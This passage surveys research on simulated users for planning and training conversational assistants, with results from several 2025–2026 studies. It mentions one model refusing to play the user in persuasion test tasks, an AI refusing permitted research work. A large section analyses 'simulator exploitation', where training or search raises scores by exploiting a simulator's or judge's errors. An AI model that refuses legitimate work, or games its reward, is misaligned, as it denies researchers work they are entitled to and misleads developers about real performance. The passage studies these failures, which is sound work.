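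GDP-Zero's simulated user has no persona, so its plans suit a typical user. In *Simulating Before Planning*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced User-Tailored Dialogue Planning (UDP), which first infers what sort of person the user is. They wrote eight personas for emotional support and 16 for the donation task. The donation personas combine features such as income, compassion and how the person makes decisions.

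UDP has three trained parts. The first estimates the user's persona, starting from random noise and refining the estimate after each message, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. The second predicts the user's reaction to each possible strategy as a list of numbers representing the reaction's meaning, which takes much less computation than writing the reaction out. The calculation assumes that the user's reactions drift over the conversation towards an endpoint typical of their persona. The third part uses the conversation, the persona and the predicted reactions to choose a strategy, and a language model then writes the reply.

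The table shows the share of simulated conversations in which each method reached its goal.

| Method | Donation | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|
| No planning | 44.5% | 64.0% |
| GDP-Zero | 32.8% | 59.5% |
| TRIP | 49.5% | 80.8% |
| UDP | 59.8% | 83.2% |

TRIP is an earlier method that prompts a language model to infer the user's thoughts and next action. GDP-Zero did worse than no planning on both tasks, possibly because it planned for an average user but was tested with users who were poor, unsympathetic or hard to comfort.

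UDP's advantage may be partly due to the test, because the simulated users had the same types of persona it was trained on. A real user may not fit any of the types a developer thought of. UDP also tended to comfort people for longer before making suggestions. When three annotators compared it with TRIP, they preferred UDP's comforting more often than TRIP's, but its suggestions less often.

### Predicting what the other person will think

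A user's reaction depends on what they notice and believe, so some planners predict these as well. *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) represents each moment of an interaction as the state of the surroundings, what each person observes and does, and mental states such as beliefs and goals. Its planning method, Foresee and Act, drafts an action, predicts the next moment and then revises the draft. For the founder, it might predict that she will take a question about the figure she gave as an accusation and defend the figure, so the assistant would explain why it is asking.

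The researchers tested Foresee and Act in 100 role-played interactions from SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two characters pursue private goals. GPT-4o always played the other character. The method raised goal-completion scores by up to 18%, but some combinations of models showed no gain or did worse. The improvement was larger when the characters competed than when they cooperated. The method takes little extra compute because it adds only one prediction and one revision. But it predicts only one future for one draft, so it can't estimate how many users would react a certain way, such as 35% of founders leaving.

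A model that acts better doesn't necessarily predict better. Acting without predictions, GPT-4.1 scored 6.04 out of 10 and Llama 4 scored 4.52. When the two models instead supplied predictions for an agent, the agent's scores were almost identical, at 6.34 and 6.36. A developer could therefore use a cheaper model for the predictions. *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (2026) records estimated mental states along with actions, dialogue and outcomes for use as training data.

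### Looking ahead during training

The assistant could also look ahead during training and then reply without searching. Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preference Tree Optimization* for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. GPT-3.5 played 96 patients who smoked or were obese, and a small model, Llama-2-7B, played the counsellor.

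At each turn, the counsellor wrote several replies, and the researchers simulated the next five messages after each. GPT-3.5 then graded each resulting conversation with two questionnaires, one on satisfaction and one on the relationship with the counsellor. The researchers paired the best and worst replies and kept the pair if the scores differed by at least 0.1. They trained the counsellor to make the better reply in each pair more probable, and repeated the process seven times.

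The average score rose from 3.45 before training to 3.98 in the best version with look-ahead and 3.78 in the best version that graded each reply without simulating what came next. The difference between the two trained versions was statistically significant only on the relationship questionnaire. So most of the improvement came from comparing replies, and the benefit of simulating five more messages is uncertain.

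*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) instead trains the agent itself to predict what will happen after it acts. The experiment with users used τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which both the agent and the simulated customer can use tools. An 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, first attempted the tasks, and the researchers recorded what followed each of its actions. About 60% of the training examples were responses from tools, such as database records, and 40% were messages from the customer.

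In training, the model reasons about what will come next and writes a prediction. When it predicts a customer's message, it earns a reward if a separate program finds the prediction close enough in meaning to the actual message. In one example, the agent has explained how to check a phone's settings. The model reasons that the customer might find the settings correct, find an error or not find them. It then predicts that the customer will say the settings are right but picture messages still fail, which is what the simulated customer went on to say.

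Training the agent to predict raised its success rate from 31.9% to 38.8% without any reward for completing tasks. Training on task success alone gave 38.0%, and combining the two gave 43.7%. A control that used the same data but rewarded only the correct output format reached 32.2%, so the gain came from learning to predict.

The share of predictions that human annotators judged to contain everything important rose from 13% to 61%. This includes predictions of tool responses as well as customer messages, so it doesn't show how well the agent learned to anticipate people. The share of invalid tool calls also fell from 24.9% to 8.8%, so part of the improvement came from the agent understanding the tools better.

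### When the same model plans and grades

The table shows who played the user in the main tests of these methods, who graded the results, and what part real people had.

| Method | User | Grader | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP-Zero | ChatGPT in planning, people in the live test | ChatGPT, then participants | 40 talked to it |
| UDP | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 | Compared replies |
| Nested rollouts (persuasion) | GPT-4o-mini in planning | GPT-3.5 | Compared conversations |
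| Foresee and Act | GPT-4o | Automatic evaluator | None |
| Preference trees | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | None |
| Next-response prediction | Qwen3-235B or GPT-4.1 | Benchmark's success test | Checked predictions |

Only GDP-Zero was tested with people who could react in ways the simulator hadn't predicted. Annotators who compare finished replies can say which reads better, but not whether they would have continued the conversation.

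A test with simulated users is circular when those users share the planner's errors. In the business-plan example, planning leads the assistant to choose blunt criticism instead of the question. A test with the same simulator would show the score rising from 0.66 to 0.72, while the score with real founders falls from 0.64 to 0.50. The developer would see an improvement and release a worse assistant. Simulating more test conversations would make the apparent improvement statistically more certain.

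Using the same model to write and grade replies adds a second problem, because the model may be biased towards text like its own. In the GDP-Zero study, ChatGPT chose its own unplanned replies over those of human persuaders 89% of the time. Its replies may have been more persuasive, but ChatGPT's choices can't establish that.

In the preference-tree study, GPT-3.5 simulated the patients and also graded the counsellor. Baruch and colleagues argue that using one model for both roles is not the main risk, because the model was fixed in both and an assistant can learn to exploit any automatic grader. They also note that the grader's scores had correlated moderately with human ratings. They are right that a different grader would not remove the risk, but a second model might detect some of the errors that the first one misses. A model grading conversations with itself is likely to rate its own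 patients' reactions as natural. Even different models share many tendencies, so the final test should be with real users who are free to leave.

### When looking ahead is worth the cost

Planning can help only when it changes the reply. Suppose the simulator is perfect and that, without planning, the assistant already asks the question first in 80% of conversations and is blunt in the rest. With the real scores from the example, planning would add 0.14 in the remaining 20%, an average gain of 0.028. If the wait made 5% of founders give up before the reply arrived, the average score would fall by 0.05 × 0.64 = 0.032, so the assistant would do better to answer at once.

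Look-ahead therefore makes most sense for decisions that are rare, important and hard to undo, such as how to respond to someone who plans to resign on Monday. The user may accept a short wait for such an answer, and the assistant can skip the search for routine messages. But even a long search may choose the wrong reply if such replies haven't been tested on real users in a randomized trial.

If the same kind of decision comes up thousands of times, it takes less compute to run the simulations once, during training. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, trained a small model to choose the assistant's strategy, using simulated conversations in which ChatGPT played both sides and supplied the reward. The system runs no simulations when it replies to a user, and it needs about as much text from the large model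 as ordinary prompting does. In simulated tests, it raised the success rate from 77% to 85% in emotional support and from 69% to 84% in tutoring.

In bargaining, the assistant played a buyer, and its reward depended on the price. Reinforcement learning increased the buyer's average share of the difference between the two sides' target prices from 23% to 34%, counting a failed deal as zero. But the buyer reached a deal in only 61% of negotiations, down from 66%, because pushing for a lower price made some simulated sellers refuse. A developer who cared more about reaching a deal than about price would have needed a different reward.

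## Training assistants on simulated conversations

Deng and colleagues trained only the planner, which chooses a strategy, and left the large model that writes the replies unchanged. Most newer methods instead use simulated users to train the model that writes the replies.

### One training step

Suh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used a typical setup, in which the simulated user has a hidden goal. For example, a simulated founder might want to find out whether her business plan is sound enough to quit her job for, but open with only "can you look over my business plan?" The conversation runs for up to five user messages, a limit that covers 91% of real WildChat conversations. Two LLM judges then score it with access to the goal, so they can give a low score to a polished answer that misses it.

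Some simulated users are harder to help than others, so a score of 6 could be good or bad. GRPO deals with this by comparing several conversations that start from the same point:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If five conversations with the founder score 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, their advantages are about 1.4, 0.7, 0, −0.7 and −1.4. The update makes the assistant's words in the first two conversations more probable and its words in the last two less probable. The simulator stays the same. The updated assistant then holds a new batch of conversations, and the process repeats.

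Each training step in the Berkeley experiment ran five conversations from each of 64 starting points. Training took about 300 steps, or roughly 100,000 conversations. When the simulator had a persona, all five conversations in a group used the same one. Otherwise, a mediocre reply to a patient user could have scored higher than a good reply to an impatient one.

A single score for a whole conversation doesn't show which replies raised or lowered it. Suppose the founder's conversation went well because the assistant began by asking about her two-year figure. If the assistant gave vague advice three messages later, that advice gets the same credit as the question.

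### Credit for the turns that follow a reply

Scoring each reply separately would fix this, but it undervalues questions, which solve nothing by themselves. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score a reply by simulating what comes after it. Their "multiturn-aware reward" is:

MR(a) = average of R(h, a, f), with f drawn from simulated continuations

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the reply, f is the next few turns, and R scores the resulting conversation:

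R = task success − min(λ · length, 1) + engagement

The constant λ sets the penalty for making the user read and write a lot, and an LLM judge rates engagement from 0 to 1. Training uses the same look-ahead calculation as the planner in the previous section. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to play the user, wrote the user's side of the continuations.

An example from Wu and colleagues shows why simulating later turns matters. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary assistant writes code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, without asking whether the user wants this. The trained assistant first asks what the user wants. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. A test of the code alone gave both replies zero, since the first contained the wrong code and the second contained none. With two more turns simulated, the question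 scored far higher, because the user's answer led to a correct function. Simulating more turns generally improved training, but two turns gave the best balance between benefit and computation.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on simulated conversations did better with simulated users than the same model prompted to ask questions. It solved 13.0% of programming tasks, compared with 11.0% for the prompted model, and 16.5% of mathematics problems, compared with 12.5%. In a test with real users, 201 paid participants each wrote a document with help from the trained model, the prompted model or the original model. Training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. People took longer with the prompted model than with the original, partly because it asked unnecessary questions.

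The trained model asks too many questions as well. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. A simulated user who patiently answers everything may encourage this.

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight practice environments in which a program can award points during the conversation. In one, the agent books a trip for a user with unstated preferences. In others, it guesses what the user is thinking of, tries to change the user's mind, or serves the customers from τ-bench. A language model writes the user's answers, and fixed rules track progress.

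Crediting each turn with its own points made training collapse. Most turns earn nothing, including the questions that make a later success possible. The best method gave every turn in a conversation the same credit, based on this score:

R = Σ γ^(t−1) · r_t

Here r_t is the number of points earned in turn t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later points worth less. With γ = 0.8, a point earned in turn 2 is worth 0.80 and one earned in turn 6 is worth 0.33, whereas a plain sum counts both as 1. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with discounting scored 0.565 on average across the eight environments, compared with 0.508 for one trained with the plain sum. More elaborate ways of dividing the credit between turns did not improve on this. A drawback is that discounting rewards speed, so an agent may stop asking questions before the user has made clear what they want.

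Qian and colleagues then had people play the user in two guessing games. One of the trained models guessed correctly 78% of the time with people and 61% with GPT-4o as the user. GPT-4o tended to answer "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints. So real users can be easier to deal with than simulated ones. But the researchers did not test an untrained model with people, so the result can't show that the training helped.

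### Changing only the simulator

UserRL also offers a first comparison of user simulators for training. Agents generally did better after training with GPT-4o as the user than with the cheaper Qwen3-32B. But GPT-4o also played the user in the test, so the agents may have done better because they had trained with the same simulator.

In an experiment published in May 2026, Suh and colleagues varied only the simulator, to isolate its effect on real users. They kept the starting 3-billion-parameter assistant, the judges, the scoring instructions and the training method the same. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter assistant model with a role-playing prompt. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations, much as UserLM was.

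The main test had 283 participants, recruited through Prolific. Each was randomly assigned a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic from a list, answered a few questions to help them decide what they wanted, and then wrote at least five messages. Two assistants answered each message side by side, in random positions, and the participant picked the better reply and explained why. The conversation continued from that reply. The table shows the results, with ties counted as half a win.

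| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Practising with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's training scores considerably but produced no measurable benefit for real users. Practising with the fine-tuned simulator helped modestly, as people still preferred the untrained assistant's reply about four times in ten. Participants often described the writing of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and natural, though some found it too long for a short post. They tended to find the assistant trained with role-play thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

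The first row seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which improved people's experience after training with a role-playing simulator whose prompt Suh and colleagues reused. But CollabLLM also rewarded engagement and brevity, simulated the turns after each reply, and started from a larger assistant. Any of these could explain the difference. The side-by-side test may also miss some benefits. If one assistant asks a good question and the participant picks it, both assistants see the answer, so the one that asked gains no lasting advantage. This would affect all three comparisons, and it makes the 58.1% more likely to be an underestimate than an overestimate.

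### Personas, size and type of task

Running a study with people for every variation would have been expensive, so Suh and colleagues compared more simulators on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 difficult conversations with real WildChat users. The assistant writes the last reply, and judges check it against a list of about 11 requirements written for that conversation. The judges were different models from those used in training.

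| What the assistant trained with | Wins against untrained | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | | 51.1% |
| Role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play, real opening messages | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| The same, with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| The same, with a newer 32B model | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 7B | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 14B | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 32B | 75.0% | 64.8% |
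| Real conversations, no simulator | 67.9% | 61.0% |

The personas, based on the difficult behaviours that Shim and colleagues had simulated, added little. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained without them 51.0% of the time, a margin that could be due to chance. Most of the improvement over plain role-play came from starting with a real user's message.

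A larger role-playing model did not help significantly either. Suh and colleagues suggest that it writes more fluently without becoming more like a user. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters did help, probably because a larger model can learn more from the same human data. Its fit to unseen user messages also improved slightly. The gain from 7 to 14 billion was too small to distinguish from chance.

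The last row suggests that simulated users may add little to training. Here the assistant trained without one. It received part of a real conversation, wrote one reply and got a score for it. This worked about as well as training with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator and better than training with any 14-billion-parameter role-playing version. WildBench gives this method an advantage because it also scores a single reply to a real conversation, so a question that would help later in the conversation earns no credit. In full conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than the one trained without a simulator, which is a small gain for simulating 100,000 conversations. Nobody tested the assistant trained without a simulator in conversations with real people.

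The simulator's effect also depended on the type of task. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained with plain role-play, 11.8 points more in role-playing tasks and 10.2 points more in editing. There was no significant difference in mathematics and programming. Replies became more specific, clearer and more culturally sensitive, but their calculations and code were no more accurate than the untrained assistant's, since a more realistic simulated user doesn't teach an assistant skills such as algebra. The study with people covered only writing, the kind of task where the simulator matters most.

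In the meal-kit founder's case, such training might improve how the assistant raises the problem with her two-year figure, but it would probably not help the assistant find that problem.

### Testing with unfamiliar simulators

An assistant that has learned to handle one simulator's habits should do worse with another. Suh and colleagues tested this by pairing each trained assistant with every simulator. They also built a simulator only for testing, which they fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations with newer assistants. The table shows some of the judges' average scores, out of 100. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy.

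| User in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-play | Trained with role-play and personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later chats | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with the role-playing simulator would see almost no difference between the three trained assistants, but the differences are clear in the other rows. The gap also widened over the conversation when the fine-tuned simulator played the user. Its later messages were harder to answer, and an assistant trained only with the role-playing simulator handled them worse.

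Suh and colleagues propose this test as a practical substitute for people, and it ranked the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator first, as people did. But it predicted the size of improvements poorly. In tests with the two fine-tuned simulators, the assistant trained with plain role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, while people had no preference between them. One likely reason is that the same judges scored both the training and this test, so an assistant could gain points by learning what those judges score highly. Changing the simulated user doesn't remove that advantage, so a developer should change the judges too.

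### Coaching from private thoughts

Phan and colleagues used UserRL's eight environments to test whether MIMESIS, their simulator with private thoughts, works well for training agents. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent in five of the environments and tested it in all eight. In the tests, nine simulators that weren't used in training played the user. Five were general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and four were specialized simulators.

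| Training | Average score with nine simulators |
|---|---|
| None | 18.5 |
| With GPT-5.5 as the user | 26.1 |
| With MIMESIS as the user | 29.5 |
| With MIMESIS and coaching | 31.1 |

Replacing GPT-5.5 with MIMESIS raised the average score with each of the nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. The training method mattered about as much. Training with MIMESIS but using a rival method that rewards the agent for obtaining information gave an average of only 26.6.

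The last row of the table comes from what the researchers call coached on-policy self-distillation. An ordinary reward tells the agent how well a conversation went but not what the user disliked. The private thoughts that MIMESIS writes can supply that. Suppose the agent asks the founder, "Where does the two-year figure come from?" The simulated founder might think, "It sounds like it doesn't believe me," and write only "my own research". The method then has three steps:

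1. A coaching model reads the conversation, the agent's reply, the thought and the next message, and writes a short note, such as "explain why you are asking".
2. A copy of the agent reads the note and recalculates the probability of each word in the reply the agent has already written.
3. Training makes the words of that reply more probable, with the most weight on words that the note made more likely.

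The weight of a word is:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ = log p(word | conversation, note) − log p(word | conversation)

The researchers set β to 5. A word gets a weight of 0.88 if adding the note to the copy's input raises the word's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, and 0.03 if the probability falls to 0.1. This coaching term is a small addition to the usual update from the task reward. The finished agent is not given the thoughts or notes.

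The method only reweights words the agent has already used, so a note can't directly teach it something new. The agent would learn to explain its question only if some of its practice replies already included an explanation. The simulator also makes up the thoughts, so if real founders take the question as a sign of interest, the coach will be correcting a problem that doesn't exist.

The average improvement looks less general when the scores are broken down by environment. Each environment is weighted by its number of test tasks, so travel booking makes up nearly half of the average. Replacing GPT-5.5 with MIMESIS raised the travel score only from 13.3 to 13.8. About two thirds of the overall gain came from two smaller environments. In one, the agent has to find out what a user really wants, which a more realistic training partner could plausibly help with. In the other, it has to work out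 a hidden rule for a set of numbers, and it is harder to see why realism would matter there.

With coaching, the pattern reversed. The travel score rose to 17.4, which accounts for the entire average gain. This fits the idea behind the method, because the travellers have preferences they don't state, but the evidence comes from only one kind of task.

No people took part in these tests. The Berkeley results show that an assistant can improve by 12 points with an unfamiliar simulator and still be no better for real users, so gains of 3.4 and 1.6 points may not carry over. The nine simulators' results are also not independent, because they all tested the same trained agents and one lucky training run would have raised all nine scores. The simulators also share some artificial habits. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in the persuasion tasks, which gave every agent a zero there.

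### The price of a direct test

Suh and colleagues suggest judging a simulator by the assistant it helps train. A developer trains one assistant with each simulator, keeps everything else the same, and asks real users which assistant they prefer. This test measures what the developer cares about, and it counts a simulator's errors only to the extent that they affect the assistant. The comparison should include an assistant trained without a simulator, since a simulator isn't worth running if it doesn't lead to a better assistant.

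The result applies to a particular combination of simulator, assistant and tasks. The order of the four main simulators on WildBench was the same for an assistant half the size. But both assistants were small, and all the data was in English. A much stronger assistant may write replies unlike anything in the simulator's training data, and the simulator could react to them unrealistically.

Comparing simulated messages with real ones takes far fewer resources, but only some measures of similarity seem to predict how good the resulting assistant will be. Suh and colleagues calculated nine such measures for their simulators. Simulators that matched real users in message length, in meaning and in when they ended the conversation tended to produce better assistants. Matching users' word length or capitalization made no visible difference. With so few simulators, even the relationships that did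 appear could be due to chance.

The direct test is expensive mainly because it requires a full training run for each simulator. One run took eight graphics processors about three days, or roughly 600 processor-hours. Two of the processors trained the assistant, and the other six ran the simulator and the judges. The 283 participants received $10 each, for a total of $2,830 before fees. With about 94 people per comparison, the margin of error was about 4 points. Halving it would take four times as many people.

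The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Testing four simulators means comparing five assistants, including the untrained one, which makes ten pairs. At the same precision, that would take about 940 participants, $9,400 and 2,400 processor-hours. A developer can reduce these totals by first using unfamiliar simulators and new judges to rule out the weakest assistants, then paying people to compare the best one or two with the assistant already in use.

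## How training and search exploit a simulator's errors

Suppose the simulated founder answers every question. In one practice conversation, the assistant happens to open with twelve questions. It learns about her customer survey, savings and notice period from her answers, gives excellent advice and earns a high score. Training then makes the assistant open with long lists of questions more often, although many real founders would leave the conversation if they saw one.

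Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, call it simulator exploitation when the score rises because of the simulator's errors and real users are no better off. This can happen without any intent on the assistant's part, because a training algorithm or a search over drafts favours whatever scores well. A reply can score well because it is good or because the simulator overrates it. The assistant sends the replies that the simulator overrates, whereas it merely misses an opportunity when the simulator underrates one.

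### How far small errors can move a score

Suppose a conversation has T user turns and ends with a score between 0 and 1. At every turn, the simulator's distribution over messages differs from real users' by at most e in total variation, the distance used earlier to measure user drift. For any given assistant, then:

|real average score − simulated average score| ≤ T · e

With five turns and e = 0.1, the two averages can differ by at most 0.5. If a real and a simulated user talk to the same assistant and their message distributions differ by at most 0.1, we can pair the random draws so that both users write the same message at least 90% of the time. Over five turns, the chance that the conversations diverge is at most 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Conversations that never diverge get the same score, and the scores of the others can differ by at most 1.

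Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a version of the bound for conversations that earn points at every turn. Because an early error affects all later points, this bound grows with the square of the conversation's length. In the units used here, it is e · T(T + 1)/2, or 1.5 out of a possible 5 points in the example.

Even with a small e, an assistant that scores 0.9 in simulation could, in the worst case, score 0.4 with real users. When a developer compares two assistants, the possible errors in their scores add up, so a simulated lead of 0.1 over five turns is certain to be real only if e is below 0.01. If e is measured on exact wording, it is close to 1 for most simulators, because a classifier can easily tell their messages from real ones. The bound is useful only if we group messages by reaction, such as answering, arguing or leaving,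 and if the wording within each group doesn't affect what happens next.

The error must also be small in the conversations that the new assistant produces. Wang and colleagues' proof uses the average error over that assistant's conversations with real users, which can be very different from the average in old logs. Suppose the simulator's error is 0.02 after ordinary replies and 0.6 after questionnaires, which make up 1% of the replies in the logs. The average error in the logs is 0.026, and the bound for five turns is 0.13. If training raises the share of questionnaires to half, the same simulator's average error rises to 0.31 and the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing.

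Dann and colleagues make the same point about a model that is 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial step, which an optimizer can learn to reach again and again. They propose judging a simulator by its largest error over all the assistants that might train with it:

max over assistants π of |V_real(π) − V_sim(π)|

V is the average score. By this standard, a simulator can be excellent even if it gets users' typos wrong, as long as no assistant's score depends on typos.

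### Why the best-looking reply disappoints

A planner that picks the best of many drafts has a similar problem, even if the simulator's errors average zero. Suppose the true value of each draft and the simulator's error about it are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simulated score is their sum, which has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft looks 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5 good. Its expected true value is:

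true value = simulated score × σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²)

Here σ_v² is the variance of the true values and σ_e² is the variance of the errors. Because the two are equal, the winning draft's true value is only half its apparent value, or about 1.8. With a perfect simulator, the winning draft would have had a true value of 2.5.

More search still helps in this case, although the disappointment also grows. The last column of the table changes one assumption by making one draft in 100 a questionnaire, which the simulator always scores at 8 although its true value is −2.

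| Drafts | Simulated score of the best | True value | True value with questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −2.0 |

With ten drafts, the planner rarely finds a questionnaire among them, and choosing the draft that looks best works better than choosing at random. With 1,000 drafts, it almost always finds a questionnaire and sends it.

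Errors that are independent of the true value can also make search useless if extreme ones are common enough. Suppose the errors have the same variance as before but follow a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than a normal one. The winner's true value then levels off at about 1.4 as the number of drafts grows. If the tails are heavier still, so that the chance of a large error shrinks only as a power of its size, the winner's true value eventually falls back towards that of a random draft, because the winner is then the draft with the largest error.

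The errors researchers have found in simulated users are often systematic, like the questionnaire's. For example, simulated customers become too interested after a sales pitch, and simulated users rarely leave.

Search can only choose among drafts the assistant would write anyway, whereas training changes what it writes. Suppose the assistant holds five conversations in each round, then learns to open the way the best-scoring one did. If opening with a questionnaire always scores best, the share of conversations that open this way rises from 1% to 5%, 22%, 72% and 99.8% over four rounds. Real training steps are much smaller, but there may be hundreds of them.

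### An agent that got worse with a different user

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, measured this kind of decline at Baidu. They trained customer-service agents on generated tasks. A program computed the reward from the state of the database, so an agent could not raise its reward by impressing a judge. But the agent could still learn which phrasings made the simulated customer give extra hints or agree more readily.

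The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. They varied only the simulator's temperature, a setting that controls how varied its output is. At temperature τ, the probability p of each possible next word becomes:

p^(1/τ) / Σ p^(1/τ)

A sampling temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. At 0.1, a 60–40 choice between two words becomes 98–2, so the simulated customer reacts in nearly the same way every time.

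The agent that trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards sooner. The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-bench. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the first agent's success stayed high throughout training. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, its success rose and then fell, dropping sharply on retail tasks after a peak at about 600 to 700 training steps. The agent that trained at a temperature of 1.0 earned lower rewards, but its success with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the first agent's.

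A developer who tested only with the training simulator would have seen no decline and chosen the wrong agent. The experiment doesn't show why the first agent declined. Zeng and colleagues say it exploited the simulator's predictable phrasing, but they give no examples, and it may instead have had too little practice with varied customers. Either way, adapting to one simulator made it do worse with another. GPT-4.1 is also a simulator, so the results don't show when success with real customers would have peaked.

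In the study's main result, training raised a 32-billion-parameter agent's success on τ²-bench from 40.7% to 79.5%. The training used a temperature of 1.0, which held up better in the experiment. But DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing, so part of this gain, too, may not carry over to other customers.

### Help in mathematics, harm in editing

Wang and colleagues found that the same kind of simulator can help on one task and hurt on another. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to edit documents with a user and to tutor a student in mathematics. The reward for editing was BLEU, which measures how closely the final text matches a reference text, and the reward for tutoring was based on whether the final answer was correct. In the tests, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user.

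| Training | Editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Recorded conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Simulator trained to imitate Qwen3-235B | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the prompted simulator made the assistant worse at editing than it was before training, even though the reward was the same measure used in the test. The assistant also generated about 60% more text. The simulators receive the finished document so that they know what the user wants. Wang and colleagues say that prompted simulators tend to accept bad edits and reveal the answer too early. An assistant that has learned to wait for the answer would do badly with a user who doesn't reveal it. This is a plausible explanation for the result, but the paper doesn't test it separately.

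Wang and colleagues describe their improved simulator as aligned with human behaviour, but Qwen3-235B played the user both in the conversations the simulator learned from and in the test. The last row therefore shows the benefit of practising with an imitation of the test user and does not measure the benefit of human data.

### A lesson from a cooking game

Researchers met this problem in cooperative games before language models became common. Suh and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Micah Carroll and others that used Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare meals together. Artificial players that train only with one another can settle on conventions that no person would recognize, and then cooperate badly with people. Training with a varied group of artificial partners doesn't necessarily prevent this, because the whole group may adopt the same conventions. Carroll's team trained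 a player alongside a model that imitated human players, and the trained player cooperated well with people.

The evidence for conversations is similar. Training the simulator on human messages is the remedy with the best evidence from real users. In the 283-person study, it helped where role-play did not. The remedies below have mostly been tested only with simulated users, or not at all.

### Adding variety

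Raising the simulator's temperature, as in the *LOGIGEN* experiment, is the simplest way to add variety, and it stops an agent from relying on one exact reaction to one exact phrase. But it only makes the simulator sample more freely from reactions that were already likely. If the simulated founder almost never leaves at a temperature of 1.0, the assistant will still learn that questionnaires are safe.

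Personas can make a simulator show behaviour that it otherwise wouldn't. In Suh and colleagues' tests, training an assistant with personas helped it with unfamiliar simulators, but that assistant was not one of those that people tried.

Using several models helps to the extent that their errors differ. In the earlier example with normal errors, the best of 100 drafts had a true value of 1.8. Averaging the scores of four simulators with independent errors would raise this to 2.2. If the simulators share half of their error variance, averaging would raise it only to 2.0, and adding more simulators could not raise it above 2.05. The smaller gain is more realistic because simulated users share many habits.

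A planner can also treat disagreement between simulators as a warning. Suppose three simulators score the questionnaire at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and a single question at 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6. The questionnaire has the higher average, but a planner that ranks replies by their lowest score would choose the question. Dann and colleagues describe such methods as common in other uses of learned simulators, where the program may also be penalized for actions unlike those in its data. Suh and colleagues suggest user simulators that account for their own uncertainty, but have not tested them. The method fails if all the simulators make the same mistake, because their scores then agree.

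### Keeping some simulators for testing

A developer can reserve one or more simulators for testing. This can reveal exploitation, as testing with GPT-4.1 did for Baidu's agent, but doesn't prevent it. Developers can reserve judges in the same way. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a simulator trained with a small Qwen judge learned tricks that worked on that judge, such as repeating earlier messages. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't used in training.

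Phan and colleagues ran the most extensive test of this kind. They used nine unfamiliar simulators to compare training with MIMESIS to training with GPT-5.5, and MIMESIS did better on all nine. But their training curves cover only 100 steps, and a decline like the one at Baidu might have appeared only with longer training. Steps in the two studies are not equivalent, because the batches differ.

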